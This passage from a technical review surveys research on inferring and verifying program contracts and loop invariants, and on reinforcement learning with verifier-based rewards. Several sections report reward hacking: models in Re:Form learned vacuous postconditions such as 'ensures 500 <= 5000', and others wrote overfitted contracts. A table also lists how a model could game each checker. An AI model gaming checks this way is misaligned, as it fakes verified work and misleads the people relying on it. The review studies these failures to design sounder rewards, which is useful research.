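| Prompt | Solved within 10 attempts (%) | Solved within 50 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19 | 40 |
| With instructions | 27 | 49 |
| With two similar solved problems | 61 | 76 |
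| With both | 57 | 78 |

The large gain from solved problems may partly come from copying. The researchers picked the most similar problems in the same dataset, and in one pair shown in the paper, the loops and their starting conditions are identical. The 78% figure excludes the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

When asked for an invariant that needed to pass only one of the checks, GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for the entry check and 40% for the exit check, but only 15% for the check that the invariant still holds after an iteration. It fixed only 6% of its wrong invariants when given the prover's error message, and 16% when also given values for which the invariant failed.

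More specific feedback seems to help a lot. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, asked the model to explain in steps why its rejected invariant should work. The model then translated the steps into logic so a solver could find the faulty one. In one example, the model assumed that a counter `j` equals `m + 1` when the loop ends, although its invariants implied only that `j` is greater than `m`. The model then added the missing upper limit on `j`, and the proof succeeded.

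With GPT-4.1, this method solved 445 of 460 C programs at least once in five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. The first answer was correct in about 55% of runs. On 50 programs with more difficult arithmetic, the method solved up to 47, depending on the model. Each of the 460 programs has a single loop, and the results don't show how well the method would work on a large application.

These two studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models would probably solve more. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also improved results on a benchmark of 866 problems by fine-tuning models and by sampling several answers.

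Verifiers can also filter Daikon's output. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024) describes an earlier project that combined Daikon with ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, and achieved over 90% precision and recall. Those results are far better than the ones from audits of Daikon alone, though the programs and measures differed.

### True properties that catch no bugs

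Many inferred properties are true but useless. Of the 40 correct properties that Daikon inferred in the ClassInvGen study, 27 stated only that the pointer to the object exists and never changes, and another six stated that the number of elements is not negative. Few bugs would violate either kind of property.

Language models also write trivial properties. Sun and colleagues ran ClassInvGen on a 1,635-line class from Z3, a widely used theorem prover, and asked one of Z3's main authors to review the results. The tool had produced 34 distinct invariants:

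| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 11 |
| Correct, of limited use | 5 |
| Correct but useless | 16 |
| Incorrect | 2 |

Two of the 11 useful ones had been in the code until the researchers removed them for the experiment. Many of the useless ones repeated facts that the compiler already checks.

Counting the properties that survive the tests is therefore a poor way to measure quality. Arvan and colleagues used such a count to choose Oca's prompt, and they acknowledge that it gives a trivial property the same weight as a meaningful one. A training reward based on this count would have the same flaw.

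A better measure is how many faulty programs the properties reject. Researchers can make these programs, called mutants, by slightly changing a correct one. On the nine data structures, ClassInvGen's invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 mutants that had survived the unit tests, or 11.2%. They caught none of the 84 survivors for one kind of balanced tree, although the tool had found all the main properties of that tree. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, however, and no correct property could reject those.

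Richter and Wehrheim used faulty programs written by ChatGPT instead. For 58 to 69 of the 164 problems (35% to 42%), depending on the model, at least one of the model's ten contracts was sound and let the verifier catch every faulty program.

### Properties inferred from buggy code

Arvan and colleagues also used 25 real bugs from five Java projects to test whether properties inferred from buggy code can expose the bug. They inferred properties from each buggy version without the tests that reveal the bug, then ran those tests. The bug counted as exposed if the tests violated an inferred property that held in all the fixed version's tests.

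Of 25 bugs, Oca exposed nine and Daikon four. Most of the difference comes from one project, where Oca exposed all five bugs and Daikon one. On the other 20, Oca exposed four and Daikon three. The researchers discarded false alarms by using the fixed versions of the code, which a developer still looking for a bug would not have.

One of the bugs was in a method that adds up squared errors. Both tools had inferred that the result is at least 0, and the bug violated this property when rounding produced a tiny negative number on one input. For `largest`, the same property would reject the corrected function. The recorded results alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

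The experiment left the bug-revealing tests out of the inference step, which matters because those tests can eliminate the properties that would expose the bug. A language model that reads the buggy `largest` could easily propose "the result is in the list", since the function's name suggests it. But if `[-5, -2]` is among the tests, Oca will discard that property, even if the test never checks the result. Extra tests helped ClassInvGen with correct code, but they would do harm here.

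A proof doesn't solve this problem. On the buggy code, the loop invariant "`m` is at least 0" passes all three checks because `m` starts at 0, it only increases, and the function returns it. A verifier would accept both the invariant and the unwanted postcondition.

Prasetya and colleagues warn that contracts inferred from either code or traces can inherit bugs. The models they tested worked from descriptions instead, which avoids copying bugs from the code, but the models can misread the description. For example, one task was to find the string with the longest run of a repeated letter, and the best answers, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also counted repeated digits.

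Contracts inferred from a buggy program can copy its bugs, a particular danger in training because many of the programs a model writes are wrong. Researchers can infer useful properties from reference solutions that have passed thorough tests. For the model's own unchecked programs, the contract should come from the task description or from a trusted solution.

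## Training models to write invariants, preconditions and postconditions

The simplest way to train a model to write contracts is to reward it whenever a verifier proves that the code satisfies them. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, tried this with Dafny programs and found that the models learned to write postconditions like these (`ensures` marks a postcondition in Dafny):

```
ensures -1.111 == -1.111
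ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures 500 <= 5000
```

These statements are true of every program, so the verifier accepts them, but no bug could violate them. A useful reward has to measure how strong a contract is as well as whether it is true.

### Counting the wrong outputs a contract rejects

The correct result of `largest` on `[3, 1, 4]` is 4. One way to measure the strength of a postcondition is to try it on some wrong outputs, such as 0, 1, 3 and 5:

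| Postcondition | Wrong outputs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | None | 0/4 |
| The result is in the list | 0, 5 | 2/4 |
| The result is at least as large as every element | 0, 1, 3 | 3/4 |
| Both clauses | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 4/4 |

This score isn't enough by itself. The contract "the result is 4" also rejects all four wrong outputs, but it is false for the list `[2]`. The reward must therefore depend on whether a contract is sound, meaning true of the code on every valid input, as well as complete.

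A narrow precondition can also weaken a contract. If the precondition requires more than three numbers, the contract does not apply to `[3, 1, 4]`, so all four wrong outputs satisfy it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, built a reward from this kind of score:

1. For each Dafny program, a language model proposes about five inputs, and the researchers run the program to get the real outputs.
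2. The language model proposes three plausible wrong outputs for each input. After the removal of duplicates and broken tests, about 12 pairs of an input and a wrong output remain per program.
3. The model in training sees the program without its annotations and writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants.
4. It earns 0.05 if its answer contains a Dafny file, 0.15 more if the file compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it, and finally 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. Each part depends on passing the one before.

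If the four wrong outputs above were the only tests, a verified contract with only the clause "the result is in the list" would score 0.75, and one with both clauses would score 1.

Without further rules, `ensures true` would earn 0.5, while a strong contract with a faulty loop invariant would earn 0.2. The researchers therefore give no reward for obviously empty contracts. They also give none if the model changes the program or adds assumptions for the verifier.

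They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 4,389 programs translated from Python. The training algorithm was GRPO, with eight answers per program. All the models started from versions that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Dafny. One baseline had no reinforcement learning. Another had the same reinforcement learning, but it earned the last 0.50 only if its contract was provably at least as strong as a reference contract. The main test used 232 longer programs built from contest problems, averaging almost six methods each. The table shows the 7B results with eight answers per program:

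| Training | Programs verified (%) | Wrong outputs rejected (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Reward for matching a reference | 14.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 16.8 | 27.0 | 9.1 |

The gains of 50% and 26% over fine-tuning in the paper's abstract are relative. Each is between five and six percentage points, and the first is an increase from 26 verified programs to 39. The share of wrong outputs rejected is higher than the share of programs verified, so it must include contracts that Dafny did not accept. This measure also favours SpecRL, which trained on wrong outputs produced in the same way. In the comparison with reference contracts, which is more independent, SpecRL leads the other reward by only three programs and fine-tuning by six. But SpecRL rejected the most wrong outputs at all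 four model sizes, so its advantage on that measure is probably real.

An ablation on the 1.5B model shows why both parts of the reward are necessary. When the reward ignored wrong outputs, the share of them rejected by a single answer fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but the model verified fewer programs than before reinforcement learning because it had learned to write the equivalent of "the result is 4".

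Stronger contracts can also make it easier to verify a whole program. When one function calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using the called function's contract, not its code. Suppose a program calls `largest` and then looks up the position of the result. If the contract guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element, Dafny can't prove that the lookup will succeed.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures only how closely a contract fits the code, so the contract can reproduce the code's bugs. For the buggy `largest` on `[-5, -2]`, the outputs treated as wrong could include -2, the correct answer.

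*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of postconditions for real projects, measures strength by whether a postcondition catches defective code.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

Yan and colleagues measured strength by comparing the model's contract with a reference. Their full reward has three parts: one for code that compiles, one for code that Dafny verifies, and a "subset reward" for a contract at least as strong as the reference. To earn the last part, the contract must pass two proofs:

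```
reference precondition  =>  new precondition
reference precondition  =>  (new postcondition => reference postcondition)
```

The first proof shows that the new contract covers every input the reference covers. The second shows that, on those inputs, any output the new contract accepts also satisfies the reference. Suppose the reference for `largest` requires a non-empty list and has both postcondition clauses. A contract that covers only lists of positive numbers fails the first proof, because it excludes `[-5, -2]`. A contract whose only postcondition is "the result is in the list" fails the second, because it accepts 1 as the result for `[3, 1, 4]`.

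The researchers collected about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reference contracts. They used 3,000 programs for fine-tuning, 4,500 for reinforcement learning and 512 for testing.

| Model | Training | Verified (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Fine-tuning only | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| | Reward for verification | 92.8 | 20.7 |
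| | Subset reward added | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 3B | Fine-tuning only | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| | Reward for verification | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| | Subset reward added | 75.0 | 44.7 |
| 14B | Fine-tuning only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| | Reward for verification | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| | Subset reward added | 85.9 | 55.3 |

With the verification reward, the smallest model verified as many programs as the largest, which is 28 times its size. A high verification rate is therefore poor evidence that a model writes good contracts. Adding the subset reward lowered the verification rate at every size but produced many more strong contracts.

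The gains were smaller on 300 harder programs, each made by combining several functions. The 14B model verified 14.0% of them when trained with the subset reward and extra terms to encourage variety, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone. Its contracts were at least as strong as the reference for 7.7% of the programs, up from 4.7%.

A reference can also be too weak. In one example from *SpecRL*, a method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference contract requires the item to exist if the method returns true, but allows the method to return false whether or not the item is there. This contract rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a rule that the method must return true if the first item matches. Its contract beat the reference and earned the full reward, but still accepted three wrong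 outputs. SpecRL's reward kept rising as the contract improved, and its model wrote a rule that covered every position.

Both rewards also require the contract to fit the existing code. Yan and colleagues tried their model on six buggy programs, and in three cases Dafny rejected the code because it violated the contract the model wrote. A programmer looking for bugs would want these rejections, but during training the contracts would have received no reward for verification.

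### Loop invariants for a fixed contract

Trivial loop invariants are less of a problem if the program and its contract are fixed, because the invariant `true` fails the exit check and so gets no reward.

In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) used this setting to fine-tune small models. They made two kinds of training example from 1,600 verified Dafny programs. In the first, the model had to restore a missing invariant. In the second, it was given a broken invariant with Dafny's error message and had to produce the original. They broke the invariants with 26 kinds of edit, sometimes applying several in a row. A loop through a list, for example, might have the invariant `i <= length`. Changing this to `i < length` makes it fail after the last iteration, when `i` equals the length.

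They tested the models on 472 programs from DafnyBench, a public collection of verified programs, after removing all the loop invariants. The results for Gemma-4-E4B were:

| Training examples | Verified at the first attempt (%) | Verified within five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 16.5 |
| 3,000 missing invariants | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| 18,000 broken invariants | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Both | 48.1 | 50.4 |
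| Both, with more trainable weights | 50.8 | 53.6 |

Qwen3.5-4B improved from 9.3% to 53.6% at the first attempt after training on both kinds of example.

Most of the improvement came from the 3,000 ordinary examples. Adding the broken invariants raised the scores by another four to five points, but it also took about seven times as many training steps, which may explain part of the gain. The broken invariants were supposed to teach the model to use error messages, but giving the trained model four more attempts with error messages added only about two or three points.

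In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) built their training data from a verifier's output. They had a language model rewrite the raw invariants and kept versions that passed their quality checks. Fine-tuning on this data nearly doubled the share of correct invariants generated by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Rewards for partial proofs

In reinforcement learning, a reward for complete proofs teaches the model nothing when all its attempts fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave partial credit for the proof obligations that an attempt satisfies. These are the separate facts a verifier must establish, such as that an invariant holds on entry. The score is

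Ω = Σ *w* × *r* / Σ *w*

where *r* is the share of obligations of one kind that the verifier proved and *w* is the weight of that kind. When the task is to write only the proof, obligations about invariants have a weight of 1 and postconditions 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four obligations about invariants, and an attempt proves one postcondition and three of the others. Its score is (0.5 × 1/2 + 1 × 3/4) / 1.5, or 0.67, where an all-or-nothing reward would give 0.

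The researchers count the obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding `invariant true`. They also insert invariants from a reference proof as hidden checks. For `largest`, one check might be that `m` is the largest number so far. A proof that shows only that `m` is in the list would fail it.

A complete proof earns a 2-point bonus. Changing the contract removes the bonus and subtracts 1 point, and telling the verifier to assume something subtracts 3. An incomplete proof without either form of cheating therefore always scores at least as well as a proof with one.

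The models worked as agents and could call the verifier over up to 20 turns. The table shows a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on held-out DafnyBench tasks:

| Training | Proof for given code (%) | Code and proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit helped a lot when the model had to write both the code and the proof, but added only 1.5 points when the code was given. The scores of all the trained models are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the checkpoint from each run that did best on the test tasks.

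Fine-tuning lowered this model's scores, although it greatly helped King and Koutavas's small models. Those had verified fewer than 10% of programs before fine-tuning, so they had much more to learn from finished examples. Ma and colleagues also point out that a finished proof doesn't show an agent how to repair a failed one.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run with about 200,000 calls to Dafny in which the reward rose quickly. The paper cautions that this does not establish better verification ability, because programs that compiled but did not verify also earned some reward.

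### Learning from checks that programmers wrote

Smart contracts are programs that manage money and other assets on a blockchain. Programmers often protect them with `require` statements, which cancel a transaction if a condition is false. Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025) used these statements as training data in *FLAMES*. They collected 514,506 distinct source files containing over 5 million `require` statements, hid one condition at a time, and fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B to fill it in. They trained one version on 20,000 examples and another on 100,000.

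On 5,000 difficult conditions, the larger version wrote the original or a logical equivalent 44.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the model without this training. The researchers then added generated checks to 108 vulnerable contracts and ran a known attack on each. A check succeeded if it stopped the attack and the contract still passed its ordinary tests. The table compares the best results for CodeLlama, with checks at the start of a function, and for the 20,000-example version, with checks at the start and end:

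| Type of attack | Contracts | Blocked by CodeLlama | Blocked by FLAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the contract again before it updates its records | 26 | 1 | 7 |
| Ignored failures of calls to other contracts | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic errors | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Missing access controls | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Predictable random numbers | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Getting ahead of another user's transaction | 6 | 0 | 0 |
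| Other | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 16 | 22 |

The difference of six contracts is only about one standard error, and it is between each model's results at the best of several settings. FLAMES blocked none of the attacks based on ignored failures, while the untrained model blocked four. The version trained on 100,000 examples reportedly also blocked 22 attacks, but its counts by type add up to 19.

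Some checks were true but useless. In one contract, an attacker could withdraw money repeatedly before the program reduced the balance. FLAMES added a check that the amount was greater than zero, which didn't stop the attack.

FLAMES did better on a real attack from June 2024, which exploited a function that let anyone destroy another account's tokens. It wrote a check equivalent to the published fix. But the researchers chose an attack that a check could prevent and took the check's location from the fix. They also placed the checks at known weak points in the 108 contracts. A developer who didn't know where the weakness was would need to add checks in many more places, and each could block legitimate transactions. Even at the known weak points, the checks from the larger version left the contract working normally in only 68% of cases.

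### Tests, fuzzing and proofs as checkers

Fuzzing could provide another reward, because it can look for contracts that are too weak or too strict. King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025) used it in *FuzzFeed* to help a language model improve preconditions, without training the model. They first searched for inputs that met the precondition but made the program fail, then for inputs that the precondition excluded even though the program worked on them. If the precondition for `largest` required at least two numbers, the second search could find `[2]`, which shows that the precondition is too strict.

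| Checker | Cost | What it covers | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs on chosen inputs | Low once the tests exist | Only the listed cases | Write a false rule that rejects the listed outputs |
| Fuzzing | Many runs of the program | Inputs the fuzzer happens to try | Write a rule that fails only on rare inputs |
| Proof that the code fits the contract | High | All valid inputs | Write a trivial postcondition, exclude difficult inputs or add an assumption |
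| Proof against a reference contract | High, and needs a reference | All inputs the reference covers | Exploit gaps in the reference |

The 58,256 tests in *SpecRL* cost about $250 to make. Verification took 54% of the time spent on Dafny checks during training, and running the wrong-output tests took 28%. Checking those tests by proof instead of running them would have taken about eight times as long. It therefore makes sense to combine a proof of soundness with cheap, fast tests of strength, since each catches the most obvious cheats that the other misses.

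### Better specifications or better code

Most of these studies don't measure whether a model writes better code:

| Study | What improved |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Contracts for existing programs |
| Yan and colleagues | Contracts for existing programs |
| King and Koutavas | Loop invariants for existing programs |
| Pinto and colleagues | Loop invariants for existing programs |
| Eshghie and colleagues | Checks added to existing programs |
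| Ma and colleagues | Proofs, verified programs and patches for real projects |

Only Ma and colleagues had the trained model write programs, and each task supplied the contracts. The rise from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench reflects both better code and better proofs. A correct program with an incomplete proof counts as a failure, which happened often. The researchers trained a separate model only to write proofs and let it replace the proof in each program the agent submitted. In 165 of 1,589 test attempts, the agent's version failed but the same code passed with the new proof.

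Their experiment on real repositories separates the two better. The agent had to fix an issue from SWE-bench Verified, write a small Python program with the required behaviour, and prove that this program met a given contract. Hidden tests checked the fix.

| Agent | Issues fixed before training (%) | Issues fixed after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the proof-writing model | 59.6 | 72.5 |
| Without it | 62.4 | 68.8 |

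The percentages fit a test set of 109 issues, so the first agent fixed 79 issues instead of 65. Its success rate rose steadily during training, while the other agent's showed no clear trend. But their final scores differ by only four issues, and each is the best from its run.

The training also rewarded both agents for fixes that passed the hidden tests on the training issues, so practice at fixing issues could explain the improvement. To find out whether the proofs helped, the researchers would need to train another agent on the same issues with only the reward for fixes.

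## Whether these signals reduce property violations in generated code

Tests check only a few inputs, so a model can pass more tests and still write more code that breaks its contract. Researchers have to count violations directly to find out whether traces or inferred properties reduce them.

### Counting violations

Richter and Wehrheim give a formal definition. A program P with precondition Pre and postcondition Post has a violation if there is an input *x* for which

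Pre(*x*) and not Post(*x*, P(*x*))

The violation rate is the share of test-passing programs that have at least one such input:

violation rate = passing programs that break a property / all passing programs

The rate covers only programs that pass the tests. A developer would normally discard or fix a program that fails, so the violations likely to reach users are those in passing programs.

In this invented example, two models each write one program for each of 100 problems:

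| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests | 60 | 66 |
| Passing programs that break a property | 15 | 20 |
| Violation rate | 25% | 30% |
| Passing programs that break no property | 45 | 46 |

Model B has a higher pass@1 (66% versus 60%) but also a higher violation rate. Out of 100 generated programs, a developer who uses every one that passes would get one more good program from B, but also five more faulty ones. Pass@1 alone would show only the improvement.

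Which programs are counted also matters. If the properties form a complete specification, every program that fails a correct test also violates at least one property. Counting all 100 programs would then give 55 violating programs for A and 54 for B, which reverses the order of A and B.

Violation rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same properties and inputs. Testing more inputs can reveal more violations, and weak properties reveal few. Li, Liu and colleagues warn in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that language models often write weak properties that give a false sense of security. A missing precondition raises the rate instead, because failures on invalid inputs then count as violations.

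### How often passing code breaks a property

Property-based tests generate many inputs automatically and check whether each result has a given property. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write such tests for HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Among programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private test suite failed a property test.

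The researchers also swapped the models that wrote the property tests and concluded that the rates didn't come from models writing more lenient tests for their own code. Some failures may still be false alarms, since language models can write incorrect properties. But 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. If a test takes its expected answer from a buggy reference solution, a model's program with the same bug would pass.

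A smaller study of older models found a reversal like the one in the invented example. Bose (2025), in *From Prompts to Properties*, had StarCoder and CodeLlama list the properties each function should have, then write the function. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into property-based tests for 100 problems from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 (%) | Satisfied all properties (%) |
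|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoder | 49.1 | 52 |
| | CodeLlama | 53.5 | 48 |
| HumanEval | StarCoder | 46.0 | 49 |
| | CodeLlama | 50.0 | 43 |

CodeLlama passed more unit tests on both benchmarks, but StarCoder satisfied all the properties more often. With 100 problems, the standard error of each difference is about seven percentage points, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. Each model also proposed its own properties, and StarCoder's may have been easier to satisfy.

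Bose gives weak evidence for the conclusion that unit tests overestimate correctness. The paper compares property results with pass@10, a more generous score than pass@1. StarCoder's score on the properties was slightly higher than its pass@1 score on the unit tests.

### Rejecting invalid inputs

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) measured whether programs reject inputs that break their preconditions. It used 364 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ whose reference solutions contain assertions, statements that stop the program if a condition is false. For example, one function computes the side area of a cone, and its four assertions require the radius and height to be numbers and positive.

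The researchers built invalid inputs in three steps:

1. A language model translated the assertions into logical constraints.
2. A solver searched for inputs that break a chosen set of assertions and satisfy the rest. With *n* assertions there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to try, or 15 for the cone, though some are impossible. A radius that is a piece of text, for example, can't also be positive.
3. The researchers ran the reference solution on each input twice. It had to finish normally with the assertions removed and stop at an assertion with them in place.

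Suppose the contract for `largest` required a list of numbers. The text `"cab"` would be a usable test because the corrected function returns `"c"` without an error, but the empty list would not be, because the function crashes on it even without an assertion.

The contract satisfaction rate is the share of these invalid inputs that a program rejects. The table averages the results for five open models with 12 to 15 billion parameters:

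| Prompt | pass@1 (%) | Invalid inputs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 77.7 | 0.0 |
| With the contract in words | 72.2 | 30.6 |
| With the contract and examples of invalid inputs | 71.3 | 50.9 |

The 0% score means that the models didn't add input checks they weren't asked for, not that all these programs violate their contracts. A property violation requires an input that meets the precondition, and ContractEval uses inputs chosen to break it. Richter and Wehrheim point out that Python programmers rarely check their inputs and expect callers to supply valid ones.

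The second row is more worrying because the programs still accepted about 70% of the invalid inputs even though the prompt did state the constraints. In one task, the description required the first input to be a non-empty string and the second to be a string of length one. Code from a DeepSeek model checked both lengths but not whether the inputs were strings. The model added the missing checks after it was given examples in which the function should reject numbers.

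Pass@1 fell by 6.5 points from the first prompt to the third, while the share of invalid inputs rejected rose by 51 points. Some of the new checks may have rejected valid inputs, or the longer prompt may have interfered with the main task. When the models wrote the function first and added the checks in a second step, pass@1 recovered 1.8 points, but the rejection rate fell by 3.1 points. With the best prompt, even programs that passed all the ordinary tests rejected only 51% to 59% of invalid inputs.

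### Writing the contract before the code

In *Better Specifications, Better Code*, Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes better code when it first gets a contract for the task. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to turn a task description into a contract made up of preconditions, postconditions and invariants, each stated in words and as a machine-readable expression. The original model then wrote the code from the description and the contract. Since fine-tuning didn't change the model that wrote the code, it could affect the result only through the contract.

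For training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote contracts for 3,714 programming contest problems and then a program for each. The researchers kept a contract for review if its program passed at least one test. This is a weak filter, since a version of `largest` that always returns the first element would pass on `[4, 1]`. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining contracts by hand, leaving 2,165 examples.

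The main experiment used 1,007 other contest problems and four conditions. In the last one, the fine-tuned model also checked its contract against the task description and tried up to five times to repair any faults. The table shows the number of problems solved with a single program:

| Model | No contract | Contract from original model | Contract from fine-tuned model | Checked and repaired contract |
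|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

The full method solved between 15 and 33 more problems than direct generation, a gain of 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Across all five models, adding a contract produced 25 more solutions, fine-tuning another 52, and checking and repair another 39.

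Some of the smaller gains could easily be noise. With checking and repair, DeepSeek's programs passed 32 problems that they had failed before, but failed 20 that they had passed. The net gain of 12 has a standard error of about √(32 + 20), or 7. But every model improved at every step, which is unlikely to be luck alone, even though the models were tested on the same problems.

The experiment doesn't show that the contract format caused the gain. Writing a contract gives the model extra text to work out the problem before coding, and an exact postcondition for a contest problem can be close to a slow but correct solution. A control in which the model writes an ordinary plan of the same length would separate these effects.

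Most of the contracts were also faulty. Depending on the model, the researchers judged only 176 to 426 of the 1,007 final contracts correct. For DeepSeek, programs passed 36% of the time when written from correct contracts and 14% when written from faulty ones. Gidey and colleagues acknowledge that this difference doesn't prove that better contracts lead to better code, because an easy problem makes both the contract and the program easier to write.

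The automatic checker was not very reliable. For Qwen3.5, it wrongly flagged 211 of the 526 contracts that human reviewers found acceptable and missed 185 of the 481 that needed repair. The reviewers found 526 acceptable contracts before the repair step but only 426 correct ones after it. Either the repairs broke many good contracts, or the reviewers were stricter the second time.

The researchers also gave Qwen3.5 one part of each repaired contract at a time. It solved 211 problems when given only the postconditions, 208 with only the preconditions and 204 with only the invariants, compared with 198 with no contract and 213 with all three. The differences among the three parts are too small to show which helps most.

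All these results measure test success. Gidey and colleagues did not check whether the programs satisfied their contracts, so the violation rate could have gone up or down. The contracts contain machine-readable expressions, so they could measure this rate by running the contracts they judged correct as checks on the programs that passed the tests, using new inputs.

Newcomb (2025), in *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, added explicit contracts to prompts asking six models to write whole classes. The contracts significantly raised pass@k, especially in Python and for weaker models. This study, too, reports test success rather than property violations.

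### Using broken properties to repair code

Broken properties can also guide repairs without extra training, as in *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One language model writes a program, and another proposes five properties based on the task description. The method discards any property that contradicts the public tests, then checks the program against the rest on 64 generated inputs. If the program breaks a property, the first model receives the property, the program's output and the shortest input that caused the failure, and can make up to five repairs.

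For the buggy `largest`, the feedback could be that the function returned 0 on `[-5]`, which violates the property that the result must be in the list. This describes the bug more generally than a failed test that expected -5.

The table compares the method with the best other repair method that He and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. CodeContests is another set of programming contest problems.

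| Benchmark | Model | First draft (%) | Best other method (%) | Property feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 64.4 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| CodeContests | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 38.1 | 45.8 | 49.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 55.9 |

The other methods also achieved most of the improvement over the first draft, so the properties themselves added roughly three to six points here. A separate experiment on hard LiveCodeBench problems varied only the wording of the feedback. One repair attempt raised the pass rate from 28.1% to 32.0% when the model saw a failed test, and to 36.2% when it saw the same failure described as a broken property.

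He et al. also come close to measuring a fall in violations. In one experiment, 25.3% of the first drafts gave wrong answers, and about half of these failed a check when the property checks were inserted. Roughly 13% of all programs therefore broke a property before repair, compared with 6.4% after.

Some of that fall is automatic, because the method keeps repairing a program until it satisfies those same properties or runs out of attempts. The pass rate on hidden tests, which rose from 64.4% to 74.5%, is better evidence that the repairs worked. The checks found no violations in the other half of the wrong programs.

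### Training against other kinds of violation

Reinforcement learning could penalize property violations directly, but most work on code generation uses other rewards. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) identifies functional correctness as the reward shared by several well-known systems. The closest comparison is training that penalizes static analysis warnings.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined test results with a security score from Bandit, a tool that flags risky patterns in Python code:

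reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score gives partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on 20 prompts. Bandit found nothing in any of the programs, including those from the model without reinforcement learning, so the trial can't show whether the penalty reduces Bandit's findings.

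The trial does show why a violation count needs a measure of working code next to it. Even the best version wrote invalid Python on 40% of the prompts, yet all of its output counted as clean. A test of larger models from the same paper shows the problem more clearly:

| Model | No security findings (%) | Passed all tests (%) | Valid Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 99.7 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
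| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5 | 7.6 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 96.3 | 14.3 | 83.4 |

The model that was worst at programming had the fewest violations. The reward can also favor bad code, since a program that doesn't parse can still earn 0.4 if Bandit finds nothing in it. Counting violations only among programs that pass the tests avoids this problem.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards: following the answer format, valid syntax, a clean static check, similarity to a reference solution, and passing tests. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which refine many parts of a program at once instead of writing from left to right. The table averages pass@1 over HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench:

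| Model | Before training | Static-check reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

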